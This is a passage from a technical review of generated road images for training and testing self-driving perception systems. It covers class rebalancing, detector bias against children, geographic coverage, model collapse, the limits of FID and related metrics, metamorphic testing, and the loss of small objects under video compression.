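A generator that takes a class as input can reverse the shortage. In the wheelchair example, the company could request wheelchair users in 900 of the 10,000 generated images. Wheelchair users would then appear in 1,000 of the 20,000 images in the mixture, or 5%.

Petersen, Abati and colleagues (2025), in *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection*, did this with street scenes from the dataset nuImages. Their program picks each of ten classes equally often, finds a plausible position on the ground, and has a diffusion model draw the object there. These are the detector's average precision scores on real images:

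| Class | Share of real objects | Real images only | With generated objects | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer | 0.6% | 21.7 | 25.3 | 3.6 |
| Construction vehicle | 0.9% | 35.0 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| Bus | 1.2% | 55.9 | 58.8 | 2.9 |
| Bicycle | 2.5% | 55.6 | 57.1 | 1.5 |
| Motorcycle | 2.5% | 58.2 | 60.7 | 2.5 |
| Truck | 5.4% | 55.5 | 56.9 | 1.4 |
| Traffic cone | 12.6% | 54.2 | 54.9 | 0.7 |
| Barrier | 12.8% | 51.8 | 52.6 | 0.8 |
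| Pedestrian | 24.4% | 49.7 | 49.8 | 0.1 |
| Car | 37.1% | 66.4 | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| Mean of all classes | | 50.4 | 52.0 | 1.6 |

The five rarest classes gained most. Longer training may explain part of this, because each pass through the data contained twice as many images. It can't explain all of it, because another detector trained on the same number of images, with the original objects redrawn in place, gained only 0.3 points on average. Redrawing keeps the rare classes rare, but it also keeps objects in their original positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing the classes.

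Petersen and colleagues also list results at a lower image resolution for GeoDiffusion, a generator that starts from slightly altered real layouts. It raised mean average precision (mAP) from 37.8 to 38.3, but the score for pedestrians fell from 32.0 to 30.5. These figures come from GeoDiffusion's own publication, so differences in training setup may have contributed.

*LTDA-Drive* (2025) balances the classes more directly by erasing cars from photographs and drawing cyclists or pedestrians in the gaps. It made 612 images with added cyclists and 147 with added pedestrians, for a real training set of 3,712 images.

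Requesting a class doesn't give the generator new information about it, however. Suppose the 100 wheelchair images show just five people, all in manual chairs and seen from behind. A generator trained on them can change the weather and the background, but it has no basis for drawing a powered chair from the front. A thousand new images would mostly repeat the same five people, and the detector might learn to recognize only them. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) makes the same objection to generating rare traffic signs with a trained model, since the model needs examples of those signs, which are hard to collect.

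If road data lack something, an image generator has to learn it from another source. Petersen and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, which was already trained on a huge collection of captioned images. Jeong and colleagues warn that training such a model further on road data can erase what it learned about things the road data lack, such as heavy snow. They therefore leave the diffusion model unchanged and train only a separate network that steers its output.

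Traffic signs are relatively easy to generate because an official drawing defines each one. The 2019 sign generator mentioned above turns such a drawing into a realistic image. In *Road images augmentation with synthetic traffic signs using neural networks*, Konushin, Faizov and Shakhuro (2021) added synthetic signs to real street photographs, including signs from classes absent from the training set. They used a modified VAE to choose plausible positions and GANs to match the signs to the scene. Mixing these images with real ones improved both their sign classifier and their detector.

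No official drawing exists for people, so researchers had to decide for themselves how to model wheelchair users when they built the image-synthesis program described in *WheelPose* (2024). Existing software for locating people's joints had placed one user's shins on a hand and missed a wheelchair dancer. The synthetic data improved the software's performance on wheelchair users. The task was pose estimation rather than detection from a car, but a detector trained on few images of wheelchairs could fail in similar ways.

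### Pedestrians whom detectors already miss

Detectors miss children far more often than adults, even without any generated training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight published pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Two people labeled the gender and apparent age of the pedestrians, and one of the datasets already had labels for skin tone. The latest version of the paper gives these miss rates, averaged over the eight detectors:

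| Group | Day | Night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.80% | 37.72% | 23.75% |
| Children | 41.25% | 63.20% | 43.89% |
| Men | 17.24% | 33.20% | 20.32% |
| Women | 17.32% | 36.57% | 21.52% |
| Light-skinned people | 27.31% | 47.17% | 30.15% |
| Dark-skinned people | 27.16% | 44.01% | 29.71% |

The 20-point gap in miss rate between children and adults is statistically significant for every detector. Cascade R-CNN, the best detector for adults, missed 5.12% of adults but 26.57% of children. The gender gap is small overall, but at night all eight detectors missed more women than men, and the difference was significant for six of the detectors.

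On average, the detectors did not miss dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant difference, and all three missed light-skinned people slightly more often. These results come from a single American dataset with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, so they may not hold for other places or for the systems in commercial cars.

Li and colleagues suspect that detectors miss children mainly because children appear small in the image. In that case, more pictures of children would help only if they included small, distant ones. Comparing children and adults whose bounding boxes have the same height would help separate the effect of size from the effect of children's scarcity in the training data.

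Children make up 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label, or 2.9%. Translating every photograph to night would not raise this share and could lower it, because a small figure barely affects the cycle loss and is easy for a generator to erase. Nobody has shown that this happens to children in particular. No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to add generated road images to a training set and then compare detection by age, skin tone or region. The closest substitute is the class-by-class results of Petersen and colleagues, which count all pedestrians as one class.

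### One country's streets

Road datasets also cover few places. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the main ones come mostly from a handful of American and European cities and Singapore. A generator trained on Cityscapes learns what German streets look like, so if it were given a label map of a street in Delhi, it would draw German cars and buildings. Cityscapes also has no class for auto-rickshaws, so someone would first have to label them as another vehicle.

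Perception models trained in one region do worse in some others. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (2024) tests Cityscapes-trained models on street images from six continents. It attributes the differences mainly to models misclassifying objects rather than outlining them badly. For anyone generating training images, this suggests that the look of local vehicles matters at least as much as the street layout.

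Traffic signs differ between countries, so their images can't simply be pooled. *Improving benchmarks for autonomous vehicles testing using synthetically generated images* (2019) trained a GAN on Belgian, German and Chinese signs, but could use only the classes that looked similar in all three collections. This excluded the distinctive local signs, which a detector trained in another country is most likely to get wrong.

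Models transfer what they learn about traffic rules to new countries less well than what they learn about appearances. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained a vision-language model on 200,000 samples from China and tested it in Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and elsewhere. The model's driving decisions worsened more than its scene descriptions. Moving from right-hand to left-hand traffic had a similar effect. Mirroring the images would put the cars on the other side of the road, but it would also reverse the writing on signs and license plates.

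More data from the same place may not help much. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) compares training sets of 63,000 driving scenarios for a model that predicts how a scene will develop. Training on two datasets from different places lowered the prediction error on new scenes from the second by 16.5%, compared with training only on the first. Some improvement was to be expected, because the combined set included scenes from the second dataset. More interestingly, the paper reports that training on three times as much data from the second dataset alone gave worse results than the combination, but this comes from a single, unstable training run.

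Testing in places that appear in the training data can hide these problems. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) describes an intersection in Boston without lane markings, where two driving models followed exactly the path cars had taken in the training data. When the researchers kept the test locations out of the training data, one model turned right at the intersection and left the road.

When researchers test a generator on the dataset it learned from, the result doesn't show whether its output would help a carmaker in a country the dataset leaves out, such as Brazil. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OMNIDRIVE*, trained a video generator on 700 scenes from nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore. Adding its videos to the real training data raised a detector's mAP from 34.7 to 38.4, but the test used 150 other scenes from nuScenes.

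### Training on generated images again and again

If generated images enter the training data of the next generator, errors can accumulate from one generator to the next. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, which is different from the mode collapse that occurs within a single training run.

The outcome depends on what happens to the real images. Suppose each new generator makes wheelchair users half as often as they occur in its own training data, starting from 1%. The table gives their share in the training data after each round:

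| Rounds | Only the newest generated images | Real images plus all generated ones so far | Half real, half newest generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.63% | 0.69% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.45% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.34% | 0.67% |

In the first column, wheelchair users soon disappear. In the second, they slowly become rarer because the original images make up a shrinking share of the pool. Keeping the share of real images at one half stops the decline at two thirds of the original level.

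Images can deteriorate quickly when models are trained without real data. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) repeatedly trained diffusion models on their own output. When the models started from varied photographs in five classes, most objects were unrecognizable within five rounds. Handwritten digits stayed legible but became repetitive. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that variety is bound to disappear if generated data replace all real data in every round, however large the model.

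Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reply that people don't usually throw the old data away. Earlier researchers had shown that the error of a simple linear model grows in proportion to the number of training rounds if each new dataset replaces the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the same model's error stays bounded if the data accumulate, because round $i$ adds error only in proportion to $1/i^2$, and the sum 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + … never exceeds about 1.64.

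A generator can lose rare cases even when its average error stays bounded, because they barely affect the average. In the same paper, a series of VAEs trained on celebrity portraits eventually produced essentially one face when generated images replaced the real ones. When generated images were added to the real ones instead, the faces stayed much more varied and included both men and women, but glasses and accessories disappeared. A generator trained on road images might similarly keep producing pedestrians, but none with canes or strollers.

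Opinions differ on how far real data solve the problem. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) proves that, for one type of model, repeated training converges if a constant share of the data is real. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) calls adding real data a temporary relief, partly because good real data are often scarce. Scarcity is less of a problem for a carmaker, which can keep its recordings and make new ones every day, than for a company that collects images from the internet.

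The share of real data needed to preserve a rare class can be high, however. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained generators for six rounds on small pictures of clothing, with 128 images per round and bags as the rare class. They added random noise to the generated images before reusing them, and counted a run as a failure if the most typical bags fell below half of their original share. At one noise level, more than 20% of runs failed when 72 of the 128 images were real, and fewer than 20% failed when 112 were.

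In one of the experiments, the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share after six rounds, but a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags. The noise had made the real bags less distinct and had altered other items of clothing just enough for the classifier to label them as bags, so counting the bags would not have revealed the loss.

These experiments used faces, digits, clothing and everyday photographs, so collapse over generations is a plausible but undemonstrated risk for road images. A company that trains one generator on its own recordings avoids this risk.

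### What a coverage audit has to count

Meng and colleagues recommend that any system using OMNIDRIVE's videos undergo "a dedicated coverage and bias audit", and warn that better detection scores don't replace real-world testing. They don't set out the steps of the audit, but the evidence above suggests several.

An auditor would list the groups, objects, places and conditions that matter, then compare their shares in the real images, the generated images and the final mixture. The comparison needs many images. If a generator halves a share of 1%, a sample of 1,000 generated images contains about 5 cases instead of 10, which could easily be chance, but in a sample of 10,000 the difference between 50 and 100 is clear. People should do at least part of the counting, because an automatic detector that misses wheelchair users will also undercount them. They also need to check that the objects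 are typical of their class, given what happened to the bags.

The audit should also report the detector's miss rate for each group, using real images from places that neither the detector nor the generator was trained on. Such images are scarce for some groups. *Bias Behind the Wheel* includes only 71 children in its night results. The detector Faster R-CNN missed 33.8% of them, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 24% and 45%. If generated images lowered the rate to 28%, a test of this size could not show the improvement, so the company would have to photograph more real children at night to tell whether the generated images had helped.

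## Can realism be measured, and can generated images test a driving system?

Researchers can measure how closely generated images resemble real ones, but the usual scores poorly predict whether the images will improve a detector. Generated images can also reveal possible weaknesses in a finished driving system. They can't yet replace real test images, partly because a failure may be caused by the image rather than the system.

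### What FID measures

FID compares two collections of images, not individual pictures. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, compute it with Inception-v3, a network trained to classify everyday photographs. For each image, they take the 2,048 numbers, or features, that the network's last pooling layer outputs. They then calculate the mean of each feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If both collections of features followed bell curves, the distance between them would be

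$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance for the generated images, $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those for the real ones, and $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(m - m_w)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_w)^2$, where $\sigma$ and $\sigma_w$ are the corresponding standard deviations.

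Suppose this feature measures brightness, and real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. One generator makes every scene slightly too bright, with a mean of 12 and the same standard deviation as real images, so its FID is 2² + 0² = 4. Another has the correct mean but a standard deviation of only 1. Its FID is also 0² + 2² = 4, even though its images lack most of the real variety in brightness.

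When Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur or black rectangles to portraits of celebrities, FID rose steadily with the amount of damage. FID is much less sensitive to a missing pedestrian. Its feature network, Inception-v3, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so a pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels in a Cityscapes image shrinks to about 3 by 15. The pooling layer then averages each feature over 64 positions. If, for example, a feature has the value 6.4 at the pedestrian's position and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.1. If 10% of the real images contain such a pedestrian and the generator erases all of these pedestrians, the feature adds only 0.001 to the FID. Even 100 features that responded in the same way would add only about 0.1, while SPADE's FID on Cityscapes was 71.8.

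FID also doesn't use labels, so it would stay the same if every bounding box were moved to the wrong place. Estimating it reliably takes many images. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000, while *FLORA* (2025), which fine-tunes a diffusion model to make training images for detectors, reports FIDs from 500. Five hundred images are too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features well, and datasets will seldom have even that many real images of a rare class, such as wheelchair users, for comparison.

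### Separate scores for realism and variety

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, replace the single number with two. They describe 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images by the features of another image classifier. Around each real image, they draw a sphere that reaches its third-nearest real neighbor, and they do the same for the generated images. If $R$ is the region inside the real spheres and $S$ the region inside the generated ones, then for $N$ real images $r_i$ and $N$ generated images $g_j$

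$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} 1[g_j \in R], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1[r_i \in S]$$

where $1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Precision is therefore the share of generated images that look realistic, and recall is the share of real images that the generator could roughly reproduce. Both differ from the detector scores of the same name.

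Two versions of StyleGAN had almost the same FID, but one produced good faces with limited variety, while nearly all the faces from the other were distorted. Their precision clearly differed. In another test, BigGAN's pictures of lemons had a good FID despite very low recall. Lemons vary little, so missing much of that variation barely changes the FID.

However, a single broken image can inflate recall. Suppose one feature measures darkness, with real day images at 1 and 2 and real night images at 6 and 7. The generator makes three day images, at 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, and one black rectangle at 12. If the sphere around each generated image reaches only to the nearest other generated image, the rectangle's sphere stretches from 1.8 to 22.2 and contains both real night images. The other spheres contain both real day images, so recall is 100%, although the generator has made no night scene.

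*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes a score called coverage, which uses only the spheres around real images and measures the share that contain a generated image. Here coverage is 50%, because no generated image lies near the two night images. But this score also describes whole images, so it can still miss problems with small objects and wrong labels.

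### Good-looking images that train poor classifiers

The downstream test avoids choosing features in advance. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced the entire training set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with generated images of the same classes. They trained a classifier on these and tested it on real photographs:

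| Training images | FID | Real photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 73.1% |
| Real photographs compressed and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 8.69 | 69.9% |
| BigGAN-deep, setting with the lowest FID | 7.42 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, setting with the best accuracy | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| New images from VQ-VAE-2 | 38.05 | 54.8% |

BigGAN-deep was one of the best GANs of its time, and its images looked nearly photographic. VQ-VAE-2, a relative of the VAE, had a far worse FID, but a classifier trained on its images was much more accurate than one trained on BigGAN-deep's. Across BigGAN-deep settings that differed only in truncation, the correlation between FID and classifier accuracy was 0.16. If FID predicted accuracy well, the correlation would be close to −1, since a lower FID should mean higher accuracy.

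The test also shows a generator's failures in individual classes, which an average over 1,000 classes hides. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images recognized none of the real photographs in four classes: balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula.

Replacing real images is a different task from adding to them. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the full real training set, top-5 accuracy rose by at most about 0.2 percentage points. This measure counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the classifier's five best guesses. The gain came from strongly truncated BigGAN-deep images, which had been the worst replacements. All other additions made the classifier worse. A company that wants to add generated images to its real ones therefore needs to test the two together.

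### Does FID predict detector scores?

*Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) describes the correlation between FID and detector mAP as often weak or inconsistent. *SDQM* (Zenith, Zumbrun and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports only moderate or weak correlations for earlier scores, but a strong one for a new score designed for detection data.

Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026) report much better results for FID in *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*. They used COCO, which contains everyday photographs, and VisDrone, which contains drone images, many of them showing vehicles and pedestrians. For each dataset, they made 18 training sets with one diffusion model and trained a YOLO detector from scratch on each set. The rank correlation between FID and mAP was 0.91 on COCO and 0.89 on VisDrone, where 1 would mean that a set with lower FID always produced a better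 detector.

These numbers are less impressive than they seem, because the 18 sets differ mainly in guidance, a setting for how strictly the generator follows its prompt. On COCO, every set with guidance 1 trained a better detector than every set with guidance 3, and those all did better than the sets with guidance 5. A score that ranked the three settings and the two real sets correctly, but ordered the sets within each group at random, would reach a correlation of about 0.92 on average, and FID did no better.

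Nam and colleagues also built every generated image from the layout of a real one, so all 18 sets contained the same objects in the same places. In a separate test where content varied, drone images narrowed to one type of content got a better average FID rank (6.5 out of 20) than balanced images from a different drone dataset (12.5). The researchers consider this order wrong, but that assumes the balanced images would train a better detector. A set of road images that shows only nearby cars could similarly get a good FID if its light and colors match the real images.

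Their own score, CCDM, sorts images into groups by the number and size of their objects. It is

$$\text{CCDM} = D_{\text{cond}} + D_{\text{global}} \cdot D_{\text{comp}}$$

where $D_{\text{cond}}$ is the average difference in appearance within the groups, $D_{\text{global}}$ is the overall difference, and $D_{\text{comp}}$ measures how far the group sizes differ. The best version reached correlations of 0.98 and 0.96, and takes about 13 minutes per set instead of 1.3 hours for training a detector. But the researchers picked it from 32 versions after seeing the results, and the winner differed between the two datasets. They also trained only on generated images, so these correlations may not hold when the images are added to real ones. No generated set trained as good a detector as an equal number of real images. On VisDrone, the best reached an mAP of 18.7, compared with 27.1 for real images.

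Scores of this kind help discard bad sets with little effort, especially when applied class by class. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, applied them this way to small pictures of animals and vehicles. The classes whose generated images were furthest from the real ones, such as frogs, also tended to produce the weakest classifiers. For the sets that remain, training a detector is still the only direct test.

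### DeepRoad and the source of a failure

Testing a finished driving system usually requires knowing the right answer for every test image. Metamorphic testing avoids this requirement by checking a relation between two outputs. For example, a programmer can find errors in a sine function without knowing any correct values by checking whether $\sin(-x)$ equals $-\sin(x)$.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, applied this idea to neural networks that compute a steering angle from a camera image. They trained UNIT, the combination of GAN and VAE described earlier, to turn sunny highway frames into heavy snow or rain. Since the road stays the same, the steering angle should too. If $S$ is the network under test, $i$ a sunny frame and $\tau(i)$ the version with changed weather, the number of inconsistencies is

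$$\sum_i 1\big[\,|S(i) - S(\tau(i))| > \epsilon\,\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change the tester accepts. The researchers tested three networks released by Udacity, an online school that had run a self-driving contest:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
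| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both placed above Rwightman in the contest, so the contest ranking gave no warning of this weakness.

The weakness may lie in the images rather than the network. Zhang and colleagues themselves raised this objection to DeepTest, an earlier tool that imitates rain by drawing lines over a photograph. They argued that its images are so unrealistic that nobody can tell whether the driving model or the test is at fault. UNIT's images look better, but the researchers judged them only by eye and did not run the networks on real snow footage of the same roads.

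Autumn computes optical flow, the apparent motion from one frame to the next, and uses that instead of the frames themselves. UNIT translates each frame separately, so snow or reflections can flicker in ways they wouldn't in a real video, and the flicker would appear as motion in the optical flow. This could explain why every rain image that changed Autumn's output by more than 10° also changed it by more than 40°. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Autumn may instead be bad at driving in rain.

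Even with perfect images, the test would miss some errors, because it checks only whether steering stays consistent. A network that steers toward the curb in both sun and snow would pass. Speed and braking can't be tested this way, because they should change when the road is slippery.

### Volkswagen's test with generated night images

Xu and colleagues at Volkswagen checked directly whether a test on generated images gives the same result as a test on real ones. They trained a detector five times on day images only. They then tested it on 149 real night images and on 149 day images that a CycleGAN had converted to night:

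| Class | Objects, real night | Objects, GAN night | Average precision, real night | Average precision, GAN night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,055 | 996 | 18.9 | 39.2 |
| Big vehicle | 227 | 180 | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Motorbike | 12 | 21 | 29.4 | 11.9 |
| All (mAP) | 2,294 | 1,197 | 20.5 | 18.8 |

The generated test made the detector look twice as good at finding cars as it was, and less than half as good at finding trucks, buses and motorbikes. These errors almost canceled out in the mAP, so an engineer who looked only at that average would conclude that the GAN images were a good substitute. The differences for cars, trucks and buses are large compared with the variation between the five runs, but the motorbike scores depend on very few objects.

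Xu and colleagues believe the two sets gave different results because they contained different objects. This is plausible for cars. The real night images average 13.8 cars each and the generated ones 6.7, and crowded scenes probably contain more cars that are distant or partly hidden.

This explanation is weaker for big vehicles. Similar detectors that had also trained on GAN images scored about 60 on them in real day images. Assuming the day-trained detector did about as well, its score fell from roughly 60 to 5 on the same vehicles after translation. Either the CycleGAN made the trucks too dark, or these trucks really would be that hard to see at night, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

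The researchers call the results inconclusive but note that in both real and generated night images, the detector sometimes recognized only the lower half of a truck and called it a car. They suspect this happens because headlights illuminate only that half. Generated images might therefore help to find types of failure even if they can't be used to measure how often each occurs.

A matched design would use the same objects in the real and generated images. Engineers could park vehicles and place pedestrian dummies on a closed road, photograph the scene by day and by night from the same position, and translate only the day photograph into a night image. They could then compare the detector's results on the real and generated night images object by object. Suppose the detector misses 30 of 100 dummies in each version. The miss rates are equal, but if it misses only 10 of the same dummies in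 both, the generated images are almost useless for predicting which ones it will miss, because chance alone would give an overlap of 9 on average.

If staging scenes is too expensive, engineers can match existing images by object class, size, distance and visibility, though they may overlook other differences. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) comes closer to a matched design by replacing a real obstacle on the road with 20 different generated ones at the same position. Scenes where detectors missed many objects in one generated set also tended to be difficult in the others. The correlation with the real obstacles was weaker but still noticeable, perhaps because ease of detection depends strongly on an object's position in the scene.

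### How engineers validate simulated sensor data

*Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods* (Haghighi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds that researchers most often judge the realism of simulated camera and lidar data by eye. When a real recording of the same scene exists, they can also compare it with the simulation pixel by pixel or, for lidar, measure the distance from each simulated point to the nearest real one. Without such a recording, they use FID or similar scores, or a downstream test. The review finds no standard benchmark for deciding whether a sensor model is realistic enough.

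A downstream test can reveal a large gap between simulated and real images even when the simulator gets the geometry right. In *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026), a study of roadside cameras, a detector trained on 4,748 images from the CARLA simulator reached an average overlap (IoU) of 0.54 with the labeled boxes in real images. The same type of detector trained on COCO photographs reached 0.80. Adding 500 real roadside images to the CARLA images raised the overlap to 0.89, but we can't tell whether the CARLA images helped without a detector trained on the same 500 real images and no CARLA images.

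A simulator that is good for training can still be misleading for testing. Validating it for testing therefore requires running the finished system on matching real and simulated inputs and comparing its errors. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (2024) did this for vehicle detection and lane keeping, using simulated images that a GAN had made more realistic. With a good CycleGAN, the system's outputs were similar to those on real images. But scores that rate one image at a time predicted the system's errors very inconsistently. Even a score that compares the object classes in a pair of images had correlations of at most 0.36 with those errors.

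### A test protocol

A company that wants to know whether generated images improve its detector could proceed as follows:

1. **Set aside real images first.** The final test should contain only real images, from drives that neither the generator nor the detector has used. Measuring a miss rate of about 30% for pedestrians at night to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 of them, and more if many come from the same few scenes.
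2. **Check that the labels still fit.** People should compare a random sample of generated images with their boxes and count erased, added and displaced objects. If they find no errors in 300 images, the true share of faulty images could still be as high as 1%. Rare classes need their own samples.
3. **Vary the share of generated images.** The engineers could train with 0%, 10%, 25% and 50% generated images, with the same number of training steps each time. They should choose the best share on a separate set of real images, because choosing it on the final test would make the result look too good.
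4. **Repeat every training run with different random seeds.** If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in some of Volkswagen's experiments, five runs per setting can reliably show only differences of more than about 4 points. A difference of 2 points would take about 18 runs per setting.
5. **Report every class under every condition.** Besides mAP, the results should include miss rates at a fixed number of false alarms, for example for cyclists in rain. The company should decide before the test how large a loss in any of these groups would rule out the new detector.
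6. **Confirm failures found with generated images.** If the detector misses a truck in a generated snow scene, engineers should look for the same failure in real snow or stage it on a closed track. Until they reproduce it, the fault may lie in the image. A detector that passes every generated scene still has to pass the real test.

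## Did diffusion models remove these risks?

Diffusion models have made generated road scenes much more realistic, but most of the risks remain. Small objects still get lost, partly because a VAE compresses the video before the diffusion model processes it. Labels can still be wrong, and rare conditions are still underrepresented. Some developers have also returned to adversarial training to make diffusion models fast enough for simulation. There, a driving system reacts to generated video, and errors can build up.

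### How a driving video generator works

A video contains too many pixels for a diffusion model to process cheaply, so most driving generators work on a compressed version. Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveLaW*, describe one such system, from the carmaker Xiaomi and Huazhong University of Science and Technology. It continues a driving video as follows:

1. The encoder of a VAE compresses the most recent camera frames into latent codes.
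2. The program adds positions for the future frames and fills them with random noise.
3. A diffusion network removes the noise in 30 steps, guided by the compressed past frames and a text that gives the car's speed and direction.
4. The VAE's decoder turns the finished codes into images. In this system, it also removes the last of the noise.

Each latent position covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels in eight consecutive frames, so a frame of 1,280 by 704 pixels has 40 × 22 = 880 positions. A block contains 32 × 32 × 8 × 3 = 24,576 color values, and the latent code represents them with 128 numbers, 192 times fewer. The training videos have eight frames per second, so each position covers one second.

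A distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels has about the same area as one position. Depending on where it lies on the grid, it spans two to six positions, which also contain parts of the road and buildings behind it. A traffic light of 10 by 25 pixels would fill about a quarter of one position. If it turned from green to red within that second, the same 128 numbers would have to encode both colors, the moment of the change and the background.

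### What compression loses

Researchers can isolate the VAE's effect by encoding and decoding real video with no diffusion step in between. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, did this at comma.ai, a company that develops driver assistance. A separate network estimated the car's motion and the position of the lane lines from the video, and the researchers measured its average error with and without compression:

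| Estimate | Error on original video | Error after compression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.464 m/s | 0.594 m/s | 28% |
| Turning rate | 0.00211 rad/s | 0.00254 rad/s | 20% |
| Sideways speed | 0.0422 m/s | 0.0439 m/s | 4% |
| Position of lane lines | 0.159 m | 0.160 m | 1% |

Compression barely affected lane lines, which are long and high in contrast. It affected forward speed estimates most, possibly because they depend on how far small details move between frames. The extra error of 0.13 m/s, about half a kilometer per hour, is small, but this VAE reduces the data only 48-fold and compresses each frame separately, so its compression is much milder than DriveLaW's. The frames are also just 256 by 128 pixels. A pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels in a frame 1,280 pixels wide would shrink to about 4 by 10 before reaching the VAE.

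The loss is easier to see in text. *ZYT-World* (2026) presents a generator that the driving-system developer ZYT built for cars with seven cameras. The developers encoded and decoded 248 real clips, then ran text-recognition software on the words and numbers it had been able to read in the originals. Each reading scored 1 minus the share of characters that changed, so "STOP" read as "STQP" would score 0.75. The average score was 0.47 with the large decoder from Wan, a general video generator, and 0.33 with ZYT's own decoder, which is 60 times faster.

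The usual scores barely differed between the two decoders, and the fast decoder did slightly better on LPIPS, which compares learned features. A developer who checked only these scores could switch to the fast decoder without noticing that signs had become much harder to read. Video from either decoder would be a poor source of training images for reading license plates, because the characters in the image would often differ from the label.

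Stronger compression makes this worse. In *GRACE*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut the number of positions that Wan processes by a factor of nearly eight, which made generation 11 times faster. They report the most damage to small objects, with distant faces, text on signs and thin structures often breaking or disappearing while the scene as a whole stays intact. Yet the model's score on the VBench benchmark for generating videos from a starting image fell only from 87.92 to 87.90. The damage was less severe at a higher resolution, where each object covers more positions. These were general videos, not driving scenes, but distant pedestrians are also small and could be damaged in the same way.

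Fast motion also causes problems. Xia and colleagues found visible distortions when the car or the objects around it moved quickly, which they attribute to their VAE's strong compression. To reduce the distortions, they add noise to areas of fine detail and have the diffusion network redraw those areas. This improved FID from 6.1 to 4.6, but they concede that it doesn't solve the underlying problem. The redrawn areas look sharper, but the network still has to guess what a smeared object was, as a super-resolution network does with a blurred character.

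A more direct solution is to stop compressing over time. In *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained Wan's VAE to keep a separate set of codes for every frame instead of one for every four, because driving scenes change quickly. A 33-frame clip needs 33 sets of codes instead of 9, so the diffusion network must process almost four times as much data. The VAE still compresses each frame's width and height, so small objects remain at risk.

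### Discriminators inside diffusion systems

DriveLaW trained its VAE partly with a discriminator to counter the usual blur. It gave the discriminator each original together with its reconstruction and used the resulting signal to improve fine detail. There are other ways to get sharp images. ZYT trained its fast decoder without a discriminator, by comparing learned features of the original and decoded frames.

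ZYT uses adversarial training for a different purpose, to speed up generation. In a simulator, the driving system chooses an action and the generator has to draw what the cameras would record next. ZYT's original diffusion model needs 40 steps and processes a whole clip at once, including its future, so it can't react to the car. The developers turned it into a fast model in four stages:

1. The model learns to generate each group of four frames from earlier frames only.
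2. It learns to reach a clean result in a few steps.
3. It generates whole clips from its own earlier output, and training pushes the distribution of these clips toward that of the original model.
4. A discriminator compares generated clips with real ones. It receives all seven camera views together, so it can penalize a truck that looks different in two of them.

If $D(\hat z)$ is the discriminator's raw output for the generated codes $\hat z$, after the program has added some noise to them, the adversarial loss in the last stage is

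$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}^{G} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + e^{-D(\hat z)})\big]$$

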